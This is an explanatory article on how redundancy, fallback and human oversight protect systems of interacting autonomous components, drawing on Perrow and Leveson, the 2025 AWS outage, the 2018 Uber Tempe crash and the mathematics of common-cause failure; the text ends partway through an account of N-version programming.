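# Safeguards against failures of interacting autonomous components: redundancy, fallback and human oversight in regulation

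## What are interacting autonomous components, and how can they be safeguarded?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it without a person directing each step. Driverless cars, aircraft autopilots and share-trading programs are examples. Each combines sensors, software and often moving parts, and works among other machines and people who respond to what it does. Engineers protect such systems with backup parts, procedures for stopping safely and human supervisors, and regulators in several industries require some of these protections.

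A hypothetical delivery robot, about the size of a large suitcase, carries groceries through a small town. It runs along the pavements on six wheels and has to cross one railway line. A few of its owner's employees can watch its camera feed from an office.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose a dog on a long lead wanders in front of the robot. A laser scanner measures distances, a camera captures an image, and counters on the wheels measure the robot's speed. A perception algorithm turns these measurements into a description, such as "moving object, probably an animal, four metres ahead, crossing from the left". A planner, another piece of software, compares the available moves (carry on, slow down, stop, steer round) and selects "slow down". A controller then adjusts the current to the wheel motors and uses the wheel counters to check that the robot is slowing. The dog's owner sees the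 robot slow and reels in the lead, a cyclist brakes, and another company's robot, following close behind, stops. All of this changes what the robot's sensors measure next, and the cycle repeats.

Engineers call this a feedback loop. The MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson bases her account of accidents on it in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). In her account, a controller is any person or program that issues commands, and each controller has a process model, a stored picture of the current state of whatever it controls. Commands can go wrong when the model does not match reality, either because it was flawed from the start or because feedback arrived late, wrong or not at all. The robot's map is part of its process model, so if the map shows the railway crossing as ordinary pavement, the planner may choose badly there even with perfect sensors.

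What counts as a component depends on where one draws the system's boundary. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a system as a set of interacting components, each of which is itself a system, with the division stopping when any further structure is of no interest. A system's environment is everything outside its boundary that it interacts with, including people and weather. The laser scanner is a system to the firm that makes it, while the town council sees the whole robot as one component of a street.

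The same choice comes up with large AI models. The robot's maker might replace the perception algorithm and the planner with one trained model, and count one component instead of two. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper that applies safety engineering to AI, warns that the lower count is not reassuring, because such a model combines a vast number of components, inputs and human choices into one, and accidents can still happen without any part failing.

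### Component failure and interaction failure

A *component failure* occurs when a part stops meeting its specification, for example when the robot's scanner goes dead or a wheel motor seizes. Avižienis and colleagues describe a sequence in which a fault (a cracked solder joint in the scanner) causes an error (a wrong distance in the robot's memory), which can then cause the robot to fail. Many errors never do, because the robot fails only if the error affects the service it provides to others, for instance by making it run into a bollard.

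A fault can also go unnoticed until something else depends on the faulty part. This is called a *latent failure*. For example, the robot's spare battery could die in March without anyone checking it. This would have no effect until June, when the main battery cuts out and the robot needs the spare.

An *interaction failure* is harm that arises from how parts affect one another, even if each part meets its specification. Suppose a robot starts over a railway crossing while a man is standing just beyond the rails. The obstacle detector correctly reports an obstacle one and a half metres ahead. To protect small children on the pavement, the speed rule sets the speed to zero whenever an obstacle is within two metres. The robot therefore stops with its wheels between the rails and stays there until the man moves. An inspector who tested the detector and the speed rule separately would pass both.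 The failure arises because nobody wrote a requirement that the robot stay off the crossing until there is room to leave it.

By the definitions of Avižienis and colleagues, the robot as a whole failed even though none of its parts did. A service fails when it departs from its specification, or when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, a manual for finding hazards of this sort, state more generally that accidents can come from unsafe interactions among components that have not failed and that satisfy their requirements.

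Two sound rules can also conflict. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a driverless car that comes up behind a badly parked vehicle in a lane with a solid double white line. Unless the lane is wide enough for two cars with a metre between them, the car may have to break either the rule against crossing the line or the rule requiring a metre of clearance.

Writers use several names for such events. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, uses "system accidents" for cases where two or more failures, even small ones, combine in a way that no designer foresaw. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that parts can also combine to cause accidents when none of them has failed, so Perrow's category is narrower than interaction failure. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of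 Standards* (2024) applies the idea to general-purpose AI and contrasts "system failures" with "isolated failures". Perrow holds that accidents from plain component failure are vastly more frequent than system accidents. Leveson holds that losses among parts "working as designed" are growing in number and importance, which is compatible with Perrow's claim.

### Tight coupling

The robot on the rails is in danger only if a train arrives before somebody fixes the problem. *Tight coupling* means that a change in one part reaches others so fast that people have little time or slack to intervene. Perrow lists the signs: processing cannot wait, steps must come in a fixed order, only one method will reach the goal, and supplies, equipment and staff have little slack. In a loosely coupled system, delays do little harm and people can often improvise a substitute.

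On the pavement, the robot is loosely coupled to the people around it. If it stops for ten minutes, they walk round it and the groceries arrive late. On the crossing, with a train due, the coupling is tight because the same stop has consequences within seconds. Two robots travelling half a metre apart are also tightly coupled, because the one behind must brake almost as soon as the front one does.

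Perrow distinguishes coupling from what he calls interactive complexity, which Dulac and colleagues define as the potential for unplanned and unexpected interactions that people cannot see or cannot immediately understand. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can stand in for an absent one. Perrow is concerned with systems that are both tightly coupled and complex. This also suggests simplifying or decoupling systems, which adds no equipment and which Dulac and colleagues count among the most effective ways to design for safety. For example, the robot's owner could ask for a longer gap between robots or send them round by the footbridge.

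### The safeguards

*Redundancy* means having more than one component that can do the same job, so that the system keeps working if one fails. The robot might carry two identical laser scanners. If one fails, the other still measures distances.

Two identical scanners share their weaknesses, though. Wet snow can cover both, or a stone can cut the cable that powers both. A *common-cause failure* occurs when one event or shared weakness disables several redundant components together. The usual remedy is *diversity*, which means building redundant components differently so that they are less likely to fail together. The robot's maker could pair the laser scanner with an ultrasonic sensor, which detects objects by sound, and power the two through separate cables.

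Duplicating software may not prevent a failure. Leveson notes that computers carry out instructions that turn out to be unsafe, rather than wearing out or randomly stopping as mechanical parts do. A second copy of the speed rule would therefore stop the robot on the rails just as the first did. Even a second version by another team would not help if both teams worked from the same incomplete requirement. Backups also add parts and connections, and can themselves cause failures.

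*Fallback* is what a system does when it can no longer perform its normal task safely. A *fail-safe* design stops or enters a harmless state after a failure. In the robot, an electric current holds the brakes open against springs, so the brakes close and the robot stops if it loses power. Stopping is sensible on a pavement but dangerous on a railway. To cross the railway, the robot needs a *fail-operational* design, which keeps working after a failure at least long enough to reach safety. A small second battery and motor circuit could let it crawl the last three metres to the far side. Avižienis and colleagues would call this a degraded mode, in which a system still offers some of its services after losing others.

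Once across, the robot parks against a wall with its lights flashing. United Nations rules for driverless vehicles use the term *mitigated risk condition* for the stable, lower-risk state that a vehicle reaches by fallback. Older texts say "minimal risk condition". A robot that has stopped on the rails is stable in a sense, but it does not qualify because it is at much greater risk than before.

*Human oversight* means that people monitor an automated system and can correct, override or stop it. The robot's supervisor watches its camera pictures from the office and has a stop button. She can also give *remote assistance*, which is advice or confirmation from a distant person to a vehicle that continues to drive itself. Before the crossing, the robot sends her a picture with a request to confirm that the far side is clear, and it drives itself across once she does. Steering it across with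 a joystick would be remote driving.

After seeing three hundred pictures of an empty crossing, the robot's supervisor may well press "yes" on the next one without really looking. This is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough independent checking. The supervisor is also a controller in Leveson's sense, and her mental picture of the situation depends on what the robot sends. If the video reaches her eight seconds late, she can only confirm that the crossing was clear eight seconds ago. Leveson describes supervising automation as harder mental work than the direct control it replaced, and attributes many of today's operator errors to confusion about the state of the system.

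All of these safeguards aim at *robustness*, which here means continued acceptable behaviour under faults and unexpected conditions. NIST, the US standards agency, uses a somewhat stricter wording from an international technical specification, which requires a robust system to maintain its level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". If the robot slows to a crawl in thick fog and delivers late, it has not maintained its level of performance, but most people would call its behaviour acceptable. Robust parts also do not guarantee a robust system, since an obstacle detector that works flawlessly in fog, snow and darkness will still halt the robot on the rails.

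### What a regulator can order

To make the robot safe, a regulator can require a specific part, set a performance target, make the company demonstrate safety, or order it to report and correct failures. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018), from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, classifies binding rules in two ways. A rule can require an action (means) or a result (ends), and it can target one contributor to the problem (micro) or the problem as a whole (macro).

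| Instrument | What it might order for the robot | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Required part | Fit two separate braking circuits | Micro-means |
| Performance target | Stop within one metre from full speed on wet paving | Micro-ends |
| Safety management system | Run an audited process for finding, controlling and monitoring risks for as long as the robots are in use | Macro-means |
| Safety case | Present a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the robot is acceptably safe on this town's pavements and crossing | Macro-means |
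| General duty or liability | Cause no injuries, and pay if they occur | Macro-ends |
| Reporting and correction | Report every stop on the rails, find the cause and change the whole fleet | Depends on its purpose |

Reporting can fall into more than one category of the scheme. The National Academies classify a duty to disclose information as macro-means when it is meant to make a firm aware of its own part in the problem, and as micro-means when it serves a narrower end, such as informing customers. Regulators can also use incident reports to decide whom to penalise.

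In everyday use, the labels are applied less consistently than in the table. Some officials use "performance-based" for a measured target and others for a required management system, although the two place quite different demands on a company. Targets also vary in precision. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) compares two possible rules for vegetation beside a railway track. One requires that it not become a fire hazard or block the view, and the other that it stay at least three feet from the track. An inspector can check the three-foot rule with a tape measure, while the looser rule leaves more to the judgement of both the railway and the regulator.

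The instruments would deal with the robot on the rails differently. A rule that requires two braking circuits would not prevent the robot from stopping there, and a stricter braking target would make it stop there more reliably. A safety case could expose the gap if its writers considered what happens when the far side is blocked. A reporting rule does not require anyone to foresee the problem, but it helps only after a robot has stopped on the rails.

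*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that AI is too diverse and changes too quickly for fixed rules to be the main regulatory tool. It favours rules that require firms to manage their own risks under continuing human oversight. It makes an exception for AI inside a well-defined product, since an AI-assisted brake can undergo the same test as any other brake. Lawmakers can also set different requirements depending on how a system is used. In European Union law, a *high-risk AI system* belongs to a category with the strictest requirements short of a ban.

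## Why can a system fail when its parts work as designed?

Perrow and Leveson offer the two best-known explanations of why a system can be unsafe even when its parts work as designed. Perrow argues that the structure of certain systems makes some accidents unavoidable. Leveson attributes the problem to inadequate control over how the parts affect one another, which designers can often correct.

### Perrow's account

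Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which more than half of a reactor core melted. By Perrow's count, four failures combined to cause it. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but together they produced instrument readings that were correct yet misleading. The plant's designers had not considered that pockets of steam could have this effect. Following their training, the operators cut back the high-pressure injection of cooling water, which made things worse. About two hours into the accident, a person who had just arrived saw what was wrong, which may have saved the rest of the core.

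Perrow argues that small failures will keep occurring because nothing people build is perfect. In a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled, some of these failures will eventually combine and spread before anyone has worked out what is happening. Such an accident may be very rare, but Perrow calls it "normal" because the possibility is built into the system.

Better management does not easily solve this, because tight coupling and complexity call for opposite arrangements, and Perrow doubts that an organisation can combine them. Tight coupling favours central control, since events move fast and only the top of the organisation sees the whole system. But only the people closest to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults, so complexity favours leaving decisions to them.

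Extra safeguards can also cause failures. Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that they add complexity and so may create new kinds of accident. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an additional safety feature broke off inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. It stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

Perrow therefore advises abandoning, shrinking or redesigning any system of this type that could kill hundreds of people at once. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) favours a network of modules for the redesign, so that a failure in one module does not spread to the others and engineers can test each separately.

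### Leveson's account

Leveson (2011) writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that the most common accident models are based on the assumption that accidents come from component failure and can be prevented by making components reliable or planning for their failure. She accepts this assumption for the relatively simple electromechanical systems of the past but not for the complex systems engineers build today.

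Reliability is the probability that a component meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Dulac and colleagues point out that a component can be reliable but unsafe, or unreliable but safe. An operator who ignores a procedure that is wrong for the circumstances is unreliable, but may prevent an accident. The operators at Three Mile Island were reliable because they did what their training prescribed, yet the accident still happened.

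Leveson instead treats safety as "a control problem rather than a reliability problem" (quoted in the blog essay *System safety*, 2018). Engineers begin with a constraint on the whole system, such as "the delivery robot must never stand on the rails". They then list the commands that could break the constraint, such as "stop" at the railway crossing, and look for ways a controller might issue one.

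The same reasoning applies to organisations. Dulac and colleagues cite Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's analysis of the Zeebrugge ferry disaster. Different people made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable, unaware of how their choices affected one another's. A person's decision could be reasonable given the information they had and still help cause the accident.

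### Four ways for sound parts to cause harm

Components may rest on *mismatched assumptions*. The legs of NASA's Mars Polar Lander spacecraft produced spurious signals when they unfolded during descent. The software engineers had instructions to treat such signals as evidence of landing, so the software shut down the engines too early and the craft crashed. Dulac and colleagues note that the legs and the software both performed correctly.

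*Stale information* was true when a component obtained it but is false by the time the component acts on it. A delivery robot might check that a lift is empty, wait four minutes for a family to pass, and then drive in without checking again. Another robot may have entered the lift during the wait.

A *feedback loop* can make a small disturbance grow. Suppose the robots' dispatch software sends out extra robots whenever deliveries run late. On a crowded pavement the extra robots get in one another's way, deliveries run later still, and the software sends more. Automated share trading can amplify a fall in prices in a similar way.

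Recovery can also overload the system it is meant to restore. After a power cut at the depot, forty robots with flat batteries start charging at the same moment. The surge trips the circuit breaker, and when somebody resets it, all forty start charging again and trip it again.

### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

All four mechanisms appeared in a disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other organisations. The disruption began in its Northern Virginia region at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025 and lasted about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the automation that managed the network address of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which turns a service's name into the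 numerical addresses of machines.

Two kinds of component kept DynamoDB's DNS records up to date. A Planner monitored the load balancers, which spread incoming requests across servers, and periodically wrote a new plan for which load balancers to use. Enactors applied the plans. AWS ran three Enactors independently, each in a separate zone, for resilience. Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied. It then worked through a list of endpoints, the addresses customers use to reach the service, and retried whenever another Enactor was working on the same endpoint.

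The failure went as follows:

1. One Enactor (call it A) checked its plan, found that it was newer, and started work. It met unusually long delays and had to keep retrying.
2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans. A second Enactor, B, took one of these and quickly applied it to every endpoint.
3. B then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
4. At the same time A reached DynamoDB's main regional endpoint and wrote its old plan over B's new one. A's check was out of date by now, and the design did not require another.
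5. B's clean-up deleted A's plan because it was many generations old. That plan was now in use, so the endpoint lost all its addresses.
6. The loss of the active plan left the system in an inconsistent state, in which no Enactor could apply any later plan.

Each part of the DNS automation followed its design, although AWS calls the problem a "latent defect" and an outsider could reasonably count the whole automation as one faulty component. The clean-up was designed on the assumption that old plans were no longer in use, and the Enactors on the assumption that a check would stay valid until the plan had been applied. Both assumptions normally held. Having three Enactors did not help, and the collision was possible only because there was more than one.

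Engineers had identified the DNS problem by 12:38 am and restored all the records by 2:25 am. The disruption continued for nearly twelve more hours, mostly because of EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. An EC2 subsystem keeps a *lease*, a time-limited record of control, on each physical server. It renews each lease through a check every few minutes that depends on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the DNS failure. Virtual servers already running kept running, but EC2 does not start new ones on a physical server without a lease.

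When DynamoDB came back, the subsystem tried to re-establish leases across the whole fleet. There were so many leases that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout queued another attempt. AWS describes this as "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it.

Once engineers had cleared that queue, another backlog formed in the system that sends network settings to new virtual servers. AWS's load-balancing service began using new servers before their settings had arrived, so its health checks sometimes failed on working servers. The results alternated between "failing" and "healthy", and the service repeatedly removed servers and put them back. This overloaded the health-check system and delayed its checks, which triggered an automatic switch away from entire zones. A safeguard against broken equipment was removing healthy capacity, and some customers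 did not have enough left to carry their traffic.

People had to step in repeatedly:

| Time (Pacific) | What the automation was doing | What engineers did |
|---|---|---|
| By 2:25 am | No Enactor could repair the empty DNS record | Restored the DNS information manually |
| 4:14 am | Lease requests timed out and rejoined the queue | Limited incoming work and restarted selected machines |
| 4:40 am | A subsystem that reads message queues had failed and did not recover | Restored it |
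| 6:45 am | Jobs to replace data-warehouse servers piled up behind failed launches | Stopped the backlog from growing |
| 9:36 am | Health checks withdrew healthy capacity | Turned off automatic failover until 2:09 pm |
| 11:23 am | The emergency limits on requests were still in force | Began to relax them gradually |

The regions gave some of the protection that Perrow expects from modules. Customers with copies of their tables in other regions could still use those copies. But the regions were not fully separate. For about an hour and a half, users of Redshift, the data-warehouse service, could not run queries in any region with one type of login, because Redshift looked up user groups through Northern Virginia. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned but then blocked legitimate users. Its designers had built it to bypass an account-data system if that system failed to respond,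 but that night the system responded with invalid data.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car's driving system reported no sensor or system failure on the trip, and its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact.

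| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
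| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the software holds off braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | The alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator takes the wheel |

The software predicted an object's path from its classification and its previous positions. Every time the classification changed, it discarded the previous positions and started again, so it repeatedly lost the record of the woman's steady movement across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its human operators to watch for people doing that.

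By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the pedestrian would have required harder braking than the maximum Uber allowed the software to apply, 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g). In such an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second so that it could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car covered almost 19 metres in that second, and the system did not alert the operator when the delay started. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if this would prevent a collision, not if it would only make the impact less severe.

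The Volvo also had its own factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not prioritise between them if both sent commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the woman's movement, assuming the sensors worked ideally. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

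This left the operator as the only safeguard. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She had looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. Uber had put two people in each car until about five months earlier. It also had video of its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed it.

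Tempe was therefore only partly an interaction failure. The operator broke Uber's rule against using phones, and the NTSB names her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It lists Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. But the safeguards also depended on one another in a way that made her lapse fatal. The braking delay made sense only if somebody was watching the road, and Uber had switched off the factory emergency braking that could have acted when nobody was watching. Uber reduced the crew to one because a new tablet had simplified note-taking, a reason unrelated to how much the braking design relied on the operator. In Leveson's terms, the car had to brake for a person in its path, but during the one-second delay the only controller able to brake was the operator, who was just looking up from her phone.

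### Are such accidents inevitable?

The main reply to Perrow comes from researchers who study what they call *high-reliability organisations*, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick. They argue that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled and hazardous operations with very few accidents. Their examples include aircraft carriers, US air traffic control and the management of electricity grids. They credit this to agreement on safety goals, learning from near misses and simulations, and extensive redundancy in equipment and staff. They also think an organisation can be centralised and decentralised at once. For example, a carrier has a strict chain of command, but its lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

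Dulac and colleagues reply that this school studied the wrong systems. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. A carrier in peacetime can postpone flying in bad weather, and the sailor can stop a landing but cannot order one. Roberts counts an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any organisation still in business would qualify. Their criticism seems fair, but it also weakens the case for fatalism about coupling, because air traffic control shows, as Perrow himself says, that a dangerous system can be made looser and safer.

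Perrow's argument that safety measures add complexity, and so make accidents more likely, also has a gap. Dulac and colleagues point out that redundancy is the only engineering measure he considers. Replacing a hazardous material with a harmless one adds no complexity. Designers also do not have to foresee every cause of an accident, since they can equip a ship with lifeboats without knowing every way it might sink.

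Many disasters that people call normal accidents also had known causes and available fixes. Perrow largely agrees. In 2012 he reserved the term for cases in which everyone tries very hard to be safe, so he excluded Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Fukushima's operator had admitted ignoring warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. Yet the abstract of his earlier article *Fukushima and the Inevitability of Accidents* presents Fukushima as the kind of disaster that normal accidents produce. Even at Three Mile Island, three of the four failures had happened before.

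The Tempe crash supports the objection. Within nine months, Uber had changed its radar frequencies, agreed with Volvo on which braking command would take priority, made its software keep the motion history of reclassified objects, and removed the braking delay. In Uber's simulation, the new software began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. AWS also said it would fix the conflict between Enactors and limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove.

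But fixes are easier to see after an accident. Perrow notes that investigators who find conditions A and B behind an accident do not examine plants that had A and B but no accident. He also recalls that US safety inspectors declared a chemical plant in West Virginia very safe, then returned after a gas leak and found "an accident waiting to happen".

A serious accident can be "inevitable" in the long run and still be unlikely within a century. If a system has the same independent chance *p* of a serious accident every year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This approaches certainty as *n* grows for any *p* above zero, so "inevitable eventually" applies to nearly every system. The size of *p* matters far more. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of an accident within a century is about 63 per cent, and at 0.01 per cent a year it is about 1 per cent. As Leveson argues,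 simpler and more loosely coupled designs can lower *p*. Perrow's case for abandoning a system is strongest where a single accident would be intolerable and nobody can show that *p* is low.

### Perrow's framework and AI

*Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) applies the framework to AI, building on earlier papers by Maas and Chan. They consider AI systems already highly complex. Older translation programs, for instance, worked in separate steps, and a check at each step could catch an error before it spread. Modern ones do everything in a single neural network, without those checks. They were less concerned about coupling, because few systems at the time connected one model to another. That judgement is out of date, as developers now routinely run models as agents that operate other software and pass work to one another.

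Bianchi and colleagues add two properties to the two Perrow identified. *Availability* means that almost anyone can obtain and run a model, whereas few can build a reactor, so failures could start anywhere in the world. *Incompleteness* means that a model works only up to a certain level of accuracy and may do badly in situations unlike its training data. Perrow would abandon the most dangerous technologies, but Bianchi and colleagues rule this out for AI and favor better design and regulation instead.

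The argument is an analogy and includes no accident rates. Some of its examples fit Perrow's theory poorly. In one, a translation system turned "good morning" into "attack them", and an innocent man got into trouble with the authorities. This looks more like an ordinary component failure with nobody checking the output.

The framework is more useful as a guide to design. Bianchi and colleagues imagine a language model connected to the brakes and steering of a self-driving car, and suggest a screen that asks the user to confirm each operation. This would loosen the coupling by putting a pause between the model's output and the car's movement. How much it helped would depend on whether the user had time to judge the request and read it before pressing "yes".

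## How much safety does redundancy add?

Perrow objects to extra safeguards because they make systems more complex. Engineers still rely on redundancy because, in theory, it turns unreliable parts into a reliable whole. The sociologist John Downer, in *When Failure is an Option* (2009), traces the idea to a 1956 paper by the mathematician John von Neumann, who was trying to build a working computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. Von Neumann proposed feeding the same data into several identical machines and accepting the result most of them produced.

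Suppose three machines answer the same yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong with probability *p*. If their errors are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in another, the majority is wrong with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. At *p* = 0.01 this is about 0.0003, so the majority is wrong about 34 times less often than a single machine. Voting makes no difference at *p* = 0.5, and above that it makes errors more likely.

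Many systems have two parts that do the same job, such as a main pump and a spare, and need only one of them to work. If each pump fails with probability 0.0001 during a journey, and the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001, or one in 100 million. The spare would then make the system 10,000 times less likely to fail.

Downer points out that this multiplication also serves as evidence of reliability. About 30,000 journeys without a failure would give a tester reasonable confidence that a pump fails no more than once in 10,000 journeys. Demonstrating a rate of one in 100 million directly would take about 300 million journeys without a failure. Aviation regulators ask for even smaller probabilities of failure, which manufacturers can demonstrate only by multiplying. But the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent.

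### Failures with a common cause

In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost power in all four engines. A 747 can fly fairly safely on one engine. Downer recounts that the industry had thought the failure of all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. The engines restarted once the aircraft had glided below the ash.

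Engineers allow for such events with the *beta factor*, written β, which is the share of a part's failures that also disable its backup. For two parts that each fail with probability *p*, the chance of losing both is roughly

β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If *p* is 0.0001 and 5 per cent of failures are shared, the terms are 0.000005 and 0.000000009. Their sum is about 0.000005, about 500 times the figure for independent pumps. Nearly all of it comes from shared failures, so a third pump with the same weakness would hardly help.

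| Design (each pump fails once in 10,000 journeys) | Chance of losing every pump on a journey |
|---|---|
| One pump | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two pumps, 5% of failures shared | about 1 in 200,000 |
| Three pumps, 5% of failures shared by all three | about 1 in 200,000 |
| Two pumps, 1% of failures shared | about 1 in 1 million |
| Two pumps, no failures shared | 1 in 100 million |

The spare still makes the system about twenty times safer at a β of 5 per cent. The improvement cannot exceed 1/β, however reliable the individual pumps are.

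Redundant parts can share a weakness that a wiring diagram doesn't show. On one Lockheed L-1011, the same staff checked all three engines and refitted the oil lines on each without their sealing rings, and more than one engine failed. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across wide oceans must have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine.

A backup may also have a latent failure. In 1995 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) criticised the Boeing 737's rudder control, in which one sliding part did most of the work and another was a backup. The backup could break without anyone noticing, and one more failure could then cause a disaster. The spare pump could also fail unnoticed. If it fails as often when idle as when running, and mechanics test it only once in 1,000 journeys, it will be broken about 5 per cent of the time. The chance of having no working pump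 is then again about 0.000005, even if the pumps share no weakness.

### Dangers that a backup adds

Perrow wrote that two engines are better than one and four are better than two. Downer answers with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on any one of its engines. Each engine independently has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one in ten failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft.

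An engine therefore explodes with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and fails quietly with probability 0.09. The aircraft is lost if any engine explodes or if all of them fail quietly. With *n* engines, the probability of disaster is

(1 − 0.99ⁿ) + 0.09ⁿ

| Engines | At least one explodes | All fail quietly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 9.00% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 1.99% | 0.81% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 2.97% | 0.07% | 3.0% |
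| 4 | 3.94% | 0.01% | 3.9% |

Two engines are much safer than one, but a third or fourth engine increases the risk of an explosion by more than it reduces the risk of losing all power.

Downer's engines fail far more often than real ones, but more reliable engines would weaken the case for having four. Going from two engines to four removes a risk of about *p*² and adds one of about 2*pe*, where *e* is the share of failures that destroy the aircraft. The extra pair therefore helps only if *e* is below about *p*/2, which is one failure in twenty for Downer's engines and one in 200,000 for engines that fail once in 100,000 flights. Boeing used different probabilities and also argued that its 777 was safer with two engines than with four.

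### The part that switches to the backup

A switching device has to detect that the main pump has failed and start the spare. If each pump fails with probability *p* and the switch fails with probability *s*, the chance of losing the function is about *p*(*s* + *p*). With *p* at 0.0001 and *s* at 0.001, this is 0.00000011, eleven times the figure for a perfect switch. A better spare pump would make almost no difference, because the switch accounts for most of the risk.

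If designers duplicate the switch, something else has to choose between the two switches. According to a 1993 report to the FAA, quoted by Downer, some of these mechanisms "just have to work correctly". Designers try to keep them simpler than the parts they manage, but don't always succeed. Designers also have to predict what a failure will look like. In 2005 a Boeing 777 leaving Perth, Australia, pitched upwards without warning because of a faulty accelerometer. The accelerometer had a backup, but the designers had assumed that a failed accelerometer would put out zero volts. This one put out a high voltage, which the computer did not recognise as a fault.

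Sometimes a person has to switch between redundant components. In January 1989 a British Midland Boeing 737 crashed near Kegworth in England, killing more than 40 people, after its crew responded to trouble in one engine by shutting down the other. The engines were separate machines, but both depended on the same crew to identify which one had failed.

### Ariane 5 and identical software

On 4 June 1996 the European Space Agency launched the first Ariane 5 rocket. Software in the guidance computer produced a number too large for the system to hold, and the computer shut down. The backup computer ran the same software and shut down for the same reason within a fraction of a second. Without guidance, the rocket swerved to correct an error that did not exist and broke up about 39 seconds into its flight.

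For this fault, β was 1, as it would be for two copies of the delivery robot's speed rule. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* concludes that redundant software is useful only to the extent that its design faults are independent. Such independence would require programs that differ from one another.

### Does diversity restore independence?

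In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes a vote on their outputs. If the teams make unrelated mistakes, the chance that their versions fail together can again be found by multiplying the versions' individual failure probabilities. Knight and Leveson tested whether the mistakes are unrelated in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

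Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of another program that had already passed several million tests.

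Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 per cent of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 such inputs if the programs had failed independently.

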